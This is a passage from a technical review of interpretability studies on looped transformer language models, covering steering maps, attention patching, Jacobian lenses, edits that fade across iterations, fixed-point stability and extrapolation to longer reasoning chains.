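|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 iterations, run 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 iterations, run 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 iterations, run 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | | |
| 6 iterations, run 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |

Five of the twelve models with eight iterations moved one hop at a time. Others moved two hops at a time and then stayed at the answer, so Zhang and colleagues' finding that models move at the slowest sufficient speed does not hold for every model. In run 6 with six iterations, the same two layers sometimes advanced the answer by two hops and sometimes by one. Since the weights don't change, the difference must come from the state that enters the block.

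Wu and colleagues tested whether the state can select the number of hops. They froze the block and inserted a linear map J in front of it, so that the next state was F(J(h)) instead of F(h). They trained one version of J to make the next iteration advance one hop beyond the answer, and another to make it advance two. J changes each token's vector separately, so the frozen block has to look up any link elsewhere in the prompt.

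On cycles held out from the training of both the block and J, the first map produced the one-hop answer 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent without it. The second produced the two-hop answer 98.2 per cent of the time. Changing the entering state is therefore enough to make the same weights perform a different computation.

In an attention step, each position uses its own vector to set how much it reads from every other position. These amounts form the *attention pattern*, and the information copied is called the *values*. To test what the changed state does inside the block, Wu and colleagues ran the block twice from the same state, once with each map, and exchanged only the second layer's attention patterns. Inserting the two-hop pattern into the one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1 to 65.9 per cent. The opposite exchange raised the share of one-hop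 answers from 0.5 to 78.5 per cent. The attention patterns therefore account for much of the selection, but not all of it.

Copying attention patterns also worked in a version of the different-cycle test. Suppose the donor is at node C, which leads to D in its prompt but to E in the receiver's. Copying the donor's pattern should make the receiver attend to C's link in its own prompt and retrieve E, while copying the attention output should carry over D. The receiver's answer was E in 77.8 per cent of cases when the pattern was copied, and D in 80.9 per cent when the output was copied. The nodes in this test occupied matching positions in the two prompts, which may be why it worked even though copying whole states between different cycles had mostly failed.

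These figures are averages over three models, two of which Wu and colleagues had selected because their answers moved at both speeds. They found a clearer effect in the language model Ouro-2.6B, which they had fine-tuned to say who holds a letter after people pass it on up to four times. When asked about eight passes, the frozen model answered none of 256 questions correctly on its own and 251 with a trained map J. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the run with J into the run without it, only at the last iteration, gave 248 correct answers. Copying only the values, or the patterns from a different iteration, gave none.

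### Does the map select a computation or add one?

J has about 25,000 trained weights in the small models, so it might add a new computation instead of selecting one the block has already learned. Wu and colleagues examined this with five pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same starting weights and training inputs, but one was trained only on the final answer, while the other was also trained to give the correct node after every iteration. Wu and colleagues then trained the same kinds of map for both models.

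| Training of the block | One hop with J | Two hops with J |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every step | 100% | 13.2% |

A block trained to make only single hops was very hard to push into making two. If J made the hops itself, the block's training should matter much less, so this result supports selection. However, the evidence covers only one kind of map, trained in one way.

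The selection also fails more often with repetition. Applying the one-hop map before each further iteration gave the right node 99.6 per cent of the time after one iteration, 93.6 per cent after two, 57.9 per cent after three and 20.5 per cent after four. Each steered state was good enough to produce a correct answer but was evidently a slightly worse starting point for the next iteration.

It is unclear whether an ordinary run switches between one and two hops in the same way. J is an artificial addition, and Wu and colleagues have not identified a feature of the unmodified state that predicts how many hops the next iteration will make.

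### Tracing training examples to iterations

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, started from the training data instead of the intermediate results. An existing method, TracIn, estimates how much a training example z helped with a test example z′ by comparing their gradients, the directions in which each would push the weights:

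influence(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ g(z) · g(z′)

The sum runs over versions of the model saved during training. Both gradients g are taken at version k, and ηₖ is the learning rate at that point. If both examples push the weights the same way, the influence is positive, and training on z should lower the error on z′.

A loop uses the same weights at every iteration, so the gradient is the sum of one term per iteration. The term φₜ is the gradient we would get if only the weights used in iteration t could change. Replacing g(z′) with φₜ(z′) in the formula gives the influence of z on iteration t alone, and the influences for all iterations add up exactly to the original influence.

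A loop whose state is a single number shows how the split works. Each iteration computes h′ = wh + 1, with w = 0.5 and h = 0 at the start. Over three iterations, the state becomes 1, 1.5 and then 1.75, and the derivative of the final state with respect to w is 2. The first iteration contributes 0 to this derivative because w multiplies 0. The second contributes 0.5 because w multiplies 1 and the third iteration halves the effect. The third contributes 1.5 because w multiplies 1.5 and no later iteration changes the effect. In a real model, the product of the later iterations' Jacobians replaces the factor of 0.5.

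Kaissis and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer looped transformer that computes whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The model runs one iteration per bit. It was trained on strings of up to about 20 bits but was correct on every 40-bit test string. For the alternating string 0101…, the total influence of the training examples rose and fell with a period of four iterations.

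This led them to look at the state itself. At the answer position, the state after each iteration was very similar to the state four iterations later. They sorted the states into four clusters and found that, after the first few iterations, the model cycled through the clusters in a fixed order. They then replaced the model's output layer with a table that assigns "odd" or "even" to each cluster. The table gave the correct answer for all the held-out alternating strings and about 93 per cent of the ordinary 40-bit test strings.

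A period of four is what we would expect from a model that reads one bit per iteration. On the input 0101…, the number of ones so far is even, odd, odd, even, and then the pattern repeats. This parity and the next bit form four combinations, which always occur in the same order.

The perfect score on alternating strings is weaker evidence than it appears. The answer for a string that begins 0101… depends only on its length, so a state that only counted iterations in fours could also give it. The 93 per cent on ordinary test strings is more convincing, because those strings all have 40 bits, and such a counter would end in the same cluster every time and be right about half the time.

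The table still doesn't explain the loop, because using it requires the real network's final state. A full finite-state account would take the bits and move among its four states by its own rules, without running the network. Kaissis and colleagues also did no patching here, so we don't know whether moving the state from one cluster to another would change the later iterations as the cycle predicts.

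Another of their results has a simpler explanation than the one they suggest. In a 328-million-parameter chat model, the influence of mathematics examples grew almost exponentially over the iterations, and the last iteration usually contributed at least half of it. This happened whether the model ran 2 iterations or 16, and they propose that its state contains a counter. But no counter is needed if each iteration shrinks earlier changes by half or more, because the last iteration will then dominate however many there are. Measuring the Jacobian at each iteration would help distinguish the two explanations.

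### A repeated step or a deep stack?

Both hypotheses are wrong in their strict form. In most runs the intermediate nodes spread across the iterations in order, which we would not expect if looped models simply imitated the untied ones. But the same block can make two hops at one iteration and one at the next, so it is not repeating one fixed step. A better description is that training produces one update map that usually moves through the hops in order, and the state entering each iteration determines how many hops it makes. The two-feature network with ReLUs was a small example of this, since its weights never changed but the effect of an update depended on whether b was on.

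A network whose layers don't share weights can also repeat a pattern of computation. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis et al., 2026) compared looped language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with "depth-grown" ones, which start shallow and become deeper during training by copying their middle layers. The copies then train separately, so the final model has no shared weights. In both kinds of model, the contribution of attention rose and fell every four layers, which is the size of the repeated or copied block. Running a middle block of a depth-grown model several times doubled its accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks, although the model had never been trained to loop.

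Whether sharing weights helps depends on whether the models being compared have the same total number of weights or the same layer width. Zhang and colleagues built models that all execute 12 layers but have between 1 and 12 different sets of weights. When the total number of weights was the same, models with three or more sets failed to learn a harder task with 60 rearrangements at all. When the layers were equally wide instead, so that more sets meant more weights, those models did at least as well as the fully shared model.

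Some common tests can't distinguish the hypotheses once a loop has settled at a fixed point, because skipping an iteration then changes nothing and successive Jacobians are identical, however the model got there. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped models whose accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. In all 50 that solved enough inputs to test, skipping a single iteration never made a correct answer wrong, so the test didn't separate the good models from the bad ones. The informative iterations are the early ones, before the answer stops changing. Researchers have also found repeated stages of processing in looped language models, but ordinary text has no list of correct intermediate results to compare with those early states.

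## How far do information and interventions carry from one iteration to the next?

When the intermediate results for a question aren't known, it is less clear what to look for in the state. The model may also represent a concept in a form that no simple decoder recognises, so when a decoder fails to find information, that information may be gone or may only have changed form. Similarly, an intervention that works at one iteration may have no effect a few iterations later.

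### Reading Huginn layer by layer

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a hidden chain of reasoning in Huginn. They gave the model arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, told it to answer immediately, and ran its four repeated layers 16 times. If the model works in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should become readable before the final result, 7.

They decoded intermediate states with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output matrix directly to a state, and the *coda lens*, which first sends the state through Huginn's two closing layers. Both lenses score every token, and the highest-scoring token has rank 1.

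The two lenses often disagreed about the same state. After the fourth repeated layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". The coda normally receives only the fourth layer's output, which may be why it fails on the other layers' outputs.

Lu and colleagues then took the most readable layer for each lens and tracked the intermediate and final results of 67 sums that Huginn had answered correctly. Both results rose quickly in the ranking during the first few iterations, with no sign that the intermediate one came first. In most examples the two swapped order at around the sixth iteration, which remains unexplained. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy without written reasoning rose only from 3.1 per cent with 4 iterations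 to 4.9 per cent with 32 and then levelled off, while written reasoning gave at least 24.9 per cent.

Lu and colleagues find little evidence of an ordered hidden chain, but they do not rule one out. Their test would miss a chain that Huginn completes within a single iteration, and some of the link-following models did complete several hops in one iteration.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, found readable states in Huginn by using the coda to decode the state only after complete iterations. Because Huginn's training varied the number of iterations, each decoded result is exactly what the model would output if it stopped there. In 32 per cent of runs on 260 multiple-choice questions, one answer led for at least three iterations and then lost to another. The first answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and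 the new one was correct 52 per cent of the time.

Cui and Ye describe this as search and backtracking. The observation doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues, because it shows which answer is ahead but not the intermediate results behind it. A reversal is also weak evidence of search, since the value of *a* in the two-feature network changed sign through linear feedback alone. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour research project, likewise found the coda lens readable and the plain logit lens uninformative. For 732 + 359, the leading candidate for the third digit changed from 0 to the correct 9 only at the 23rd iteration.

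A model can also combine facts without any intermediate result becoming readable through its output matrix. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a small looped transformer to answer questions that chain up to ten facts. The model ranked the right answer first on nearly all of 340 new questions, typically after one iteration for a single fact and four for ten facts. Yet no intermediate result met the study's criterion for readability at any iteration.

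### A lens made from average Jacobians

The output matrix may be unable to read a state until something translates it. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens* for this in 2026. The lens takes the product of Jacobians along each prompt's trajectory and averages it over many prompts and token positions:

M = average of ∂h(target)/∂h(source)

To read a state h at the source, one computes Mh and applies the output matrix to it. If u is the output matrix's vector for the token "Italy", then Italy's score is u · Mh, apart from a rescaling. This is the same number as (Mᵀu) · h, so Mᵀu serves as a reading for Italy at the source layer. Scaled to length one, the same vector is also the direction d for three kinds of edit:

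- Adding a concept changes h to h + αd, where α sets the strength.
- Removing it changes h to h − (h · d)d.
- Swapping two concepts moves the state's component along one concept's direction over to the other's.

In ordinary transformers, Gurnee and colleagues found a band of middle layers where the lens reveals concepts that are not in the model's output, and where edits along the lens directions change the model's behaviour. However, the lens detects only what influences the target. A concept that is represented but not used contributes nothing to M, so the lens cannot distinguish it from one that is absent.

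### Why the average fades with distance

M can shrink towards zero even when every single prompt preserves the information perfectly. Suppose the state has two features, and each prompt rotates them by its own angle θ at every iteration. After k iterations, that prompt's Jacobian is a rotation by kθ, which can always be undone. Now let θ vary between prompts with a normal distribution around zero and a standard deviation of σ. The average of all these rotations is

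M = e^(−k²σ²/2) × the identity matrix

with σ in radians. If σ is 30 degrees, the factor is 0.87 after one iteration, 0.58 after two, 0.29 after three and 0.11 after four. The rotations increasingly point in different directions and cancel out. A third feature that every prompt leaves unchanged would keep its full weight in M, so an average that has mostly faded can still carry a few concepts.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise for real models. The weight the lens gives a unit direction v is the length of Mv, which is the product of three quantities. The first is the average size of the response to a change along v. The other two, each between 0 and 1, measure how well the responses agree across later token positions and across contexts. If the responses agree perfectly across positions, a direction with a response of 2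 and a context agreement of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.2, while one with a response of 0.5 and a context agreement of 0.9 gets 0.45. The lens would favour the second direction, although the first has, on average, four times the effect in a single context.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret M as an approximation to the best linear prediction of later states. The two are equal if the source states are normally distributed. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer states are far from normally distributed. Their objection to the interpretation is fair, but it doesn't affect Yan and colleagues' measurements. In the ordinary transformer Qwen3-8B, the lens's error grew with the number of layers between source and target.

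### Following "Italy" through Ouro

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the lens to looped models by unrolling the loop into virtual layers. Ouro-2.6B has 192 virtual layers, and Huginn has 68 when run for 16 iterations. They compared these models with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers, and estimated M for all three from the same 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

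As in the rotation example, M shrank with distance from the target in every model. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, Ouro's M had size 1.24 one layer before the target and between 0.13 and 0.3 more than one iteration away. Qwen's M shrank about as much at matched distances, so looping does not cause the shrinkage.

This misled Wang and Reid themselves at first. Their lens, fitted with the final state as its target, decoded only punctuation from Ouro's first three iterations. Separate lenses fitted to the end of each iteration decoded meaningful content from the second iteration onwards.

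Their main example is the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The model needs the concept "Italy" to answer, but the word does not appear in the riddle. In the middle layers of Ouro's first iteration, the lens shows only words such as "boots" and "shoe". It shows "Italy" in the second through fourth iterations. Wang and Reid then tested whether M carries the concept from one place to another when both states contain it.

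| Route | Layers apart | Does "Italy" arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to a later layer | 39 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle layers to the end of the same iteration | 11–23 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle layers of the second iteration to those of the third | 32–60 | No |

The likely cause of this loss is Ouro's training, which required the output matrix to predict the next token from the state at the end of every iteration. Each iteration has to turn its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next one builds its own internal form from that. At the end of the third iteration, the output matrix already gives the model's final choice for 92 per cent of tokens, compared with 71 per cent one layer before the end of the fourth. Distance alone doesn't explain the loss, because Ouro's route between iterations preserved the state as a whole better than Qwen's did.

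Wang and Reid show that an average linear map cannot carry the concept across the boundary, which is weaker than their claim that the boundary destroys it. They also document the loss for only one riddle. Other evidence suggests that Ouro's iterations store information in similar ways. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe on Ouro's last iteration to rank candidate answers by quality. At two middle layers, this probe's accuracy on the first iteration was within two percentage points of that of a probe trained on the first iteration.

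Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, tested Ouro on questions that combine two facts from the prompt, such as which box Bob has and what colour is in it. They copied the attention queries at the answer position, which help determine which tokens that position attends to, from the third iteration into the same layers and heads of the first. Among questions that the model got wrong after one iteration and right after three, this corrected 90 per cent in Ouro-1.4B and 97 per cent in Ouro-2.6B. Copying queries from a different question corrected 24 and 21 per cent, about as many as guessing among the four colours would.

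Information from a later iteration can therefore be useful in an earlier one if it is put in the matching place. But the method supplies a new query to every layer, so it doesn't show that a single edit would last. On natural questions, the effect was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one.

### Edits that later iterations undo

Wang and Reid also tested how long an edit has to continue. In one test, with 192 trials per model, they swapped the concept that a question depends on and checked whether the answer changed to match. In the others, they removed either that concept's direction or the ten lens directions that best reconstruct the state, and counted how many correct answers stayed correct. Huginn needs several lenses because each works only shortly before its own target, so the table refers to the iterations that each lens covers.

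| Where the edit applies | Swap changes the answer | Answer survives removal of one direction | Answer survives removal of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers | 42% | 72% | 64% |
| Ouro, iterations 2 to 4 | 38% | 71% | 0% |
| Ouro, iteration 2 only | 21% | 100% | 14% |
| Ouro, iteration 4 only | 25% | 76% | 0% |
| Huginn, last three stretches | 13% | 61% | 4% |
| Huginn, last stretch only | 13% | 61% | 0% |
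| Huginn, second-to-last stretch only | 3% | 100% | 96% |

Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer, and removing ten random directions left 88 to 97 per cent of answers unchanged. The effects therefore depend on which directions the edit removes.

In Ouro, swaps in a single iteration failed for two reasons. When a swap in the second iteration failed, later iterations had rebuilt what the edit removed. The new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of the second iteration but had fallen to 44 by the fourth, while the original answer returned to rank 1. When a swap in the fourth iteration failed, no later iteration could undo it, but the original answer was already at rank 1 and the swap raised the new one only to 11. Wang and Reid conclude that an edit has to cover every remaining iteration. Strengthening the edit does not achieve the same effect, since doubling the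 strength reduced the success rate from 38 to 7 per cent.

How much an edit needs repeating depends on the concept. Swapping countries in the second iteration alone worked in 31 of 48 trials, compared with 33 for swapping them in all three iterations. Nearly all the benefit of repeating the edit came from months (0 to 16 successes) and animals (9 to 24). Ouro's ability to repair itself is also limited. It recovered every answer after losing one direction in the second iteration, but only 14 per cent after losing ten. Wu and colleagues also applied their trained map before each of Ouro's last three iterations, so its success doesn't show that one application would have been enough.

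### Content that persists while edits fade

In Huginn, an answer stays readable for much longer, but reading it at later iterations requires a lens aimed at a later target. When the prompt asks for the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at iteration 4 decodes "Tokyo" at iterations 2 and 3, one aimed at iteration 8 decodes it at iteration 7, and one aimed at iteration 16 decodes it at iterations 14 and 15. Each lens works for only one or two iterations before its target, although the answer is there throughout.

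The effects of edits are similarly short-lived. In the table, editing the last stretch alone had almost the same effect as editing all three, while editing only the stretch before it had almost no effect. Swaps had a low success rate partly because Huginn answered only 44 per cent of these questions correctly without any edit.

Input injection probably explains how content can persist while edits fade. When Wang and Reid cut off the injected input from iteration 8 onwards, the answer's median rank went from 11 at iteration 7 to 2,749 at iteration 8, and soon reached about 40,000, no better than chance. Cutting off the input might just break the network, so their second experiment is more convincing. Partway through a run, they replaced the injected input with the input from a prompt that differed by one word. In all 30 tests, the output changed to the other prompt's answer, even when the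 switch came at iteration 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two iterations.

Huginn therefore seems to keep recomputing the answer from the unedited input, so an edit to the state fades. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) found that random noise in the state also shrinks over later iterations in Huginn, but grows in Sona, another recurrent model.

The lenses also show that an accurate account of one iteration may be of little use for predicting the effect of several. At equal distances from their targets, Huginn's lenses for iterations 8 and 12 are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so the average response over a short stretch is nearly the same at both points in the loop. But multiplying two short-range averages doesn't reliably give the long-range average. The similarity between the product and the long-range average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. The chain rule makes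 the product exact for a single prompt, but the product of averages is exact only if the responses in the two stretches vary independently from prompt to prompt. In Ouro, the similarity was at least 0.94 when the stretches met at the end of an iteration.

### Two tests of what the model can report

Two further tests gave opposite results for Huginn. In the first, Wang and Reid replaced a concept that the model was about to output with another. The new concept appeared among Huginn's top five tokens in 124 of 126 trials. In the second, they added a concept that the model had not been computing and prompted it to name what it was thinking of. None of the 97 concepts reached the top 100 tokens.

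On the first test, Ouro succeeded in 80 per cent of trials and Qwen in 69 per cent. On the second, Ouro named 31 per cent of the added concepts as its first choice, and Qwen failed. Wang and Reid suggest that a model can report newly added content only if it was trained, as Ouro was, with the output matrix applied at every iteration.

This is hard to establish with one model of each kind, because the models also differ in size, training data and input injection. The two tests also differ in which tokens they changed. The swap applied at every token position, including the one where the model answers, but the added concept went only into the tokens of the user's instruction, so attention had to carry it to the answer. Huginn's 0 out of 97 could mean that attention failed to do this, although it succeeded in Ouro under the same conditions.

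### Does this overturn the negative finding?

Wang and Reid's results weaken the case for concluding from Lu and colleagues' study that Huginn lacks any information a fixed decoder cannot read. The first lens gave this kind of false negative in Ouro, where it read punctuation and missed information the model held. The logit lens can fail for a similar reason, because it does not account for changes in form between a state and the output. The coda lens fails differently. It gives the model's current answer after complete iterations, but it may not reveal the intermediate results behind that answer.

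The evidence for an ordered chain in Huginn is still weak. "Tokyo" is the answer to the sushi question, whereas the intermediate step would be "Japan". On another version of the boot riddle, Huginn wrongly answered "Euro", and Italy barely registered in any of its virtual layers. Wang and Reid tried to change Huginn's answers to two-step questions by swapping an intermediate concept. They succeeded in 5 of 90 trials, but Huginn had answered only 25 of the 90 correctly to begin with, which makes it a poor model in which to look for intermediate steps.

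A probe that seems to read a computed value may instead be reading copies of the inputs. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) compared prompts that differ in one token and found that every token it varied left a trace in the state at the end of the prompt. This is less of a concern for "Italy", which was never in the prompt. Even a reliable reading may not be useful for steering. Kirin's probes could predict whether Ouro's answers would be correct, but pushing the state along directions derived from the probes did not improve the answers.

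A feature's effect at one iteration may not last. Removing the relevant concept only in Ouro's second iteration changes none of the 42 answers, but removing it in the later iterations as well makes 12 of them wrong. Someone who tested only the second iteration might therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

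## Can behaviour be predicted beyond the number of iterations used in training?

Once a loop's state has reached an attracting fixed point, its later behaviour is easy to predict without running more iterations. The state will not change as long as the input stays the same.

Settling helps much less when the problem itself gets longer. If a model trained on chains of up to 11 links follows a chain of 29, it has to do new computation in the extra iterations, so we need to know whether the mechanism it learned will keep working.

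### Three models that settle and one that drifts

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models for 128 iterations on 256 problems from GSM8K. They treated the state after the last iteration as an approximate fixed point and measured how far each layer's earlier outputs were from it. Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted Llama (an ordinary trained transformer turned into a looped one by further training) approached it quickly. Ouro-1.4B, which was trained with four iterations, kept drifting.

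Even in a settled loop, the state changes from layer to layer, following the same closed path in every iteration. Suppose the repeated block has two layers, L₁ and L₂, and x is a fixed point of the whole block, so L₂(L₁(x)) = x. Call the state between the layers y = L₁(x). Then L₁(L₂(y)) = L₁(x) = y, so y is a fixed point of the loop that starts at the second layer. The same argument shows that each layer's output has its own fixed point in a block with any number of layers. With L₁(x) = 0.5x + 3 and L₂(y) = y − 4, a loop that starts from 0 goes through 3, −1, 2.5, −1.5, 2.25 and −1.75, and approaches an alternation between 2 and −2.

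Attention has to settle along with the state. A layer computes its attention scores as XMXᵀ/√d, where X holds the layer's input for all tokens, M combines the query and key weights, and d is the size of the attention head. If X changes by Δ from one iteration to the next, the scores change by (ΔMXᵀ(new) + X(old)MΔᵀ)/√d. Let c be an upper limit on the size of X, and κ the size of M. The softmax changes by at most half as much as the scores, which gives

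change in attention pattern ≤ (cκ/√d) × change in the layer's input

This bound means that attention must stop changing if the state does, but steady attention does not show that the state has settled. Over eight iterations, each of Ouro's layers had very similar attention patterns from one iteration to the next, although the state was drifting. The patterns changed noticeably only in later iterations.

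A few tokens never settle even in the stable models. In Huginn, about 0.02 per cent of tokens circled, slid steadily or did something else. When a long description of the assistant's character preceded the problem, the figure rose to 0.14 per cent, and 2.8 per cent of problems contained at least one such token. Blayney and colleagues set the detection thresholds by eye, so they advise caution about the exact numbers.

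### What input injection does for stability

To find out which design choices matter, Blayney and colleagues compared untrained 12-layer loops that differed in where they normalise the state. None was stable without input injection. Most were stable with it, but the one with Ouro's arrangement was not. In one unstable design, the state grew without limit and became so large that each new contribution barely changed its direction, which made the design look stable at first.

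The update equation from earlier, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be + R, explains part of this. If we leave out the nonlinear term R, the state settles only when the spectral radius of A is below one. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so the radius is exactly one. With injection, the radius starts at about 0.82 in a very wide network that uses the common Xavier initialisation. Blayney and colleagues measured the radius in trained models and found 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models, and 0.24 in Huginn.

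Huginn and Ouro both normalise the state, so the equation does not describe them, and Huginn's value shows little about its stability. Even in the retrofitted models, A is only part of the Jacobian, which also includes the derivative of R. If the state were a single number, with A = 0.48 and a slope of 0.6 for R, every small displacement would grow by 8 per cent per iteration. The better evidence that the retrofitted models settle is that they did so when run for 128 iterations.

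Blayney and colleagues tested the role of A more directly by training small versions of Parcae, with 140 million parameters, in which a single number ρ replaces A. Training used eight iterations on average and never more than 16, and the tests went up to 128. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and text predictions got worse beyond the training range. In the stable models, the size of the state and the quality of the predictions stayed about constant. Because the models were otherwise nearly identical, this is good evidence that A affects whether a loop stays stable over extra iterations, though not that the extra iterations improve anything.

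### Do the layers keep their roles?

Blayney and colleagues also tracked how widely each layer spreads its attention. Their *mixing score* is 0 if a token attends to only one token, and 1 if it attends equally to itself and all earlier ones. Each layer's score soon became constant across iterations, so the block repeated the same sequence of narrow and wide attention in each later iteration.

In Ouro, the sequence of stages within one iteration resembled that of an entire ordinary Llama model, and in Parcae it resembled that of a matching model trained without loops. The retrofitted Llama carried out the early and late stages in its opening and closing layers and repeated only the middle stages. Huginn's sequence did not resemble that of any ordinary model that the researchers knew of. They attribute this to its repeated normalisation, which suppresses the very large activations that usually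 drive these stages.

Well past the number of iterations used in training, the retrofitted Llama kept its sequence while Ouro's drifted. The small Parcae models with ρ = 0.25 and ρ = 1 differed in the same way. If the loop settles, a description of what each layer does in the first few iterations can therefore still hold at the hundredth. The description is coarse, though, because two very different computations could have the same mixing scores.

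### Longer chains than in training

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied two small looped transformers that had to compute for longer than in training. The prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations. Each relation leads from one entity to another, and no relation leads from two entities to the same one. The model has to name the entity at the end of the chain. Training covered chains of up to 11 relations and rewarded only the final answer.

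MR-Loop ("matched recurrence") receives the prompt again at every iteration and runs for one iteration per input token, so 11 relations take 12 iterations. DR-Loop ("decoupled recurrence") receives the prompt only once, and it was trained with two to eight iterations, regardless of the chain's length. They also differ in normalisation and other details, so we can't attribute the differences in their behaviour to any single choice.

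MR-Loop keeps the current entity at a single position, the marker that ends the prompt. At each iteration, the marker attends to the next relation and replaces the entity with the one that the relation leads to. To test this, Liang and colleagues replaced the marker's state with one from another prompt just before the model applied relation 14 of 19. In 95 per cent of cases, the model applied the original prompt's next relation to the copied entity.

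DR-Loop stores each entity at the position of the relation that led to it. The computation moves along the prompt by one or two positions per iteration, and each new entity depends on the one before it.

### A direction that works at untrained iterations

In MR-Loop, the states of the relation tokens encode progress. A relation's state when the model is due to use it differs in a consistent way from its state two iterations later, after the model has used it. Liang and colleagues averaged this difference over relations 5 to 11, all within the training range, and then tested it on relation 14.

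Giving relation 14 the state it has after being used made the model tend to skip it, and the share of correct next entities fell from 93.8 to 9.4 per cent. Adding the average difference restored the share to 93.8 per cent, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. The average difference also worked at relation 17. A direction found in trained iterations therefore correctly predicted the effect of an intervention in untrained ones.

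In DR-Loop, an entity's state is useful for only a short time after it is computed. Liang and colleagues copied an early entity's state to the position that the computation had just reached, then measured the probability of the entity that should come next. This probability peaked at 0.650 with a freshly computed state, but at only 0.038 with the same entity's state from five iterations later. The output layer still decoded the right entity from the older state 96.9 per cent of the time. Adding the average difference between fresh and old states raised the peak to 0.698. The state can evidently hold an entity in a form that the output layer can decode but the next iteration can't use.

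This direction also works beyond the training range, but less well at later positions. With the same early entity and the same correction, the peak probability was 0.555 when the copy went to position 12, 0.217 for position 14 and 0.115 for position 16.

### Where the mechanisms break

The table shows how often each model gave the right final answer. The figures overstate DR-Loop's accuracy because Liang and colleagues chose its best number of iterations for each length after seeing the results.

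| Relations in the chain | MR-Loop | DR-Loop at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 96.9% |
| 19 | 70.3% | 40.6% |
| 29 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

MR-Loop almost never recovers from a mistake. In a separate sample of 64 chains with 19 relations, 21 runs got an intermediate entity wrong. None of them returned to the correct chain and stayed on it, although one still produced the right final answer. With 29 relations, all 64 runs went wrong and none recovered.

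If mistakes are permanent, the chance of a right answer is the product of the chances of getting each relation right. We can try to use this to predict the last row of the table from the first two. Suppose MR-Loop makes no mistakes on the first 11 relations and then fails at a constant rate. An accuracy of 70.3 per cent after eight more relations implies a failure rate of 4.3 per cent per relation, which would give an accuracy of about 45 per cent for 29 relations. The measured accuracy was 1.6 per cent.

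The forecast fails mainly because a longer prompt causes errors in early steps too. With 29 relations, the first mistake came at about the eighth iteration on average, well within the 12 used in training. Liang and colleagues traced this to the end marker by comparing pairs of prompts that shared their first 19 relations, with ten more relations in the longer prompt. Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the shared relations were processed identically in both runs, and only the end marker could attend to the extra ones. For relations 12 to 19, the next entity was correct 84.0 per cent of the time in the short prompts and 5.5 per cent in the long ones. Copying the end marker's state from the short run into the long run just before each step raised accuracy in the long prompts to 83.6 per cent.

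Depth also matters. The difference between due and used relations, measured along a fixed direction, shrank from 28.0 at relation 11 to 9.1 at relation 23. In DR-Loop, the model's confidence in the correct entity fell from 0.982 at the fifth relation to 0.713 at the sixteenth. More iterations did not help; on chains of 19 relations, accuracy fell from 40.6 per cent at 15 iterations to 23.4 per cent at 30.

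### Extrapolating without the intermediate steps

Success on longer problems does not prove that the model is still carrying out every step. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the model repeatedly computes

s′ = (s × x + 1) mod 50

with a new multiplier x at each step. If x is 10, both s = 3 and s = 8 lead to 31, so a model that looks ahead can ignore the difference between them. On this task, MR-Loop answered longer problems correctly even though its early intermediate values were only weakly readable. With a prime modulus, different values mostly stay different, so this shortcut is not available. MR-Loop then extrapolated with modulus 11 but failed with 19 and 29.

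Some models stay accurate beyond two or three times the training length. Movahedi and colleagues trained FPRM to combine sequences of 32 rearrangements and tested it on sequences of 128. Its accuracy was about 98 per cent on both versions of the task, while TRM, a small successor to HRM, scored 46 and 39 per cent. Adding a short convolution, which lets each position combine information from its neighbours, raised TRM's accuracy to 91 and 97 per cent. This suggests that how well the architecture fits the task can matter as much as the loop.

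### Settled on the wrong answer

A loop that settles may settle on a wrong answer. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the retrofitted Llama, one of the stable models, solved only 13 to 15 per cent of GSM8K problems with two, four or eight loops. Ouro, which drifts, solved 75 per cent with four. This shows that settling is a poor guide to accuracy, but not that it is harmful, because the models were trained very differently.

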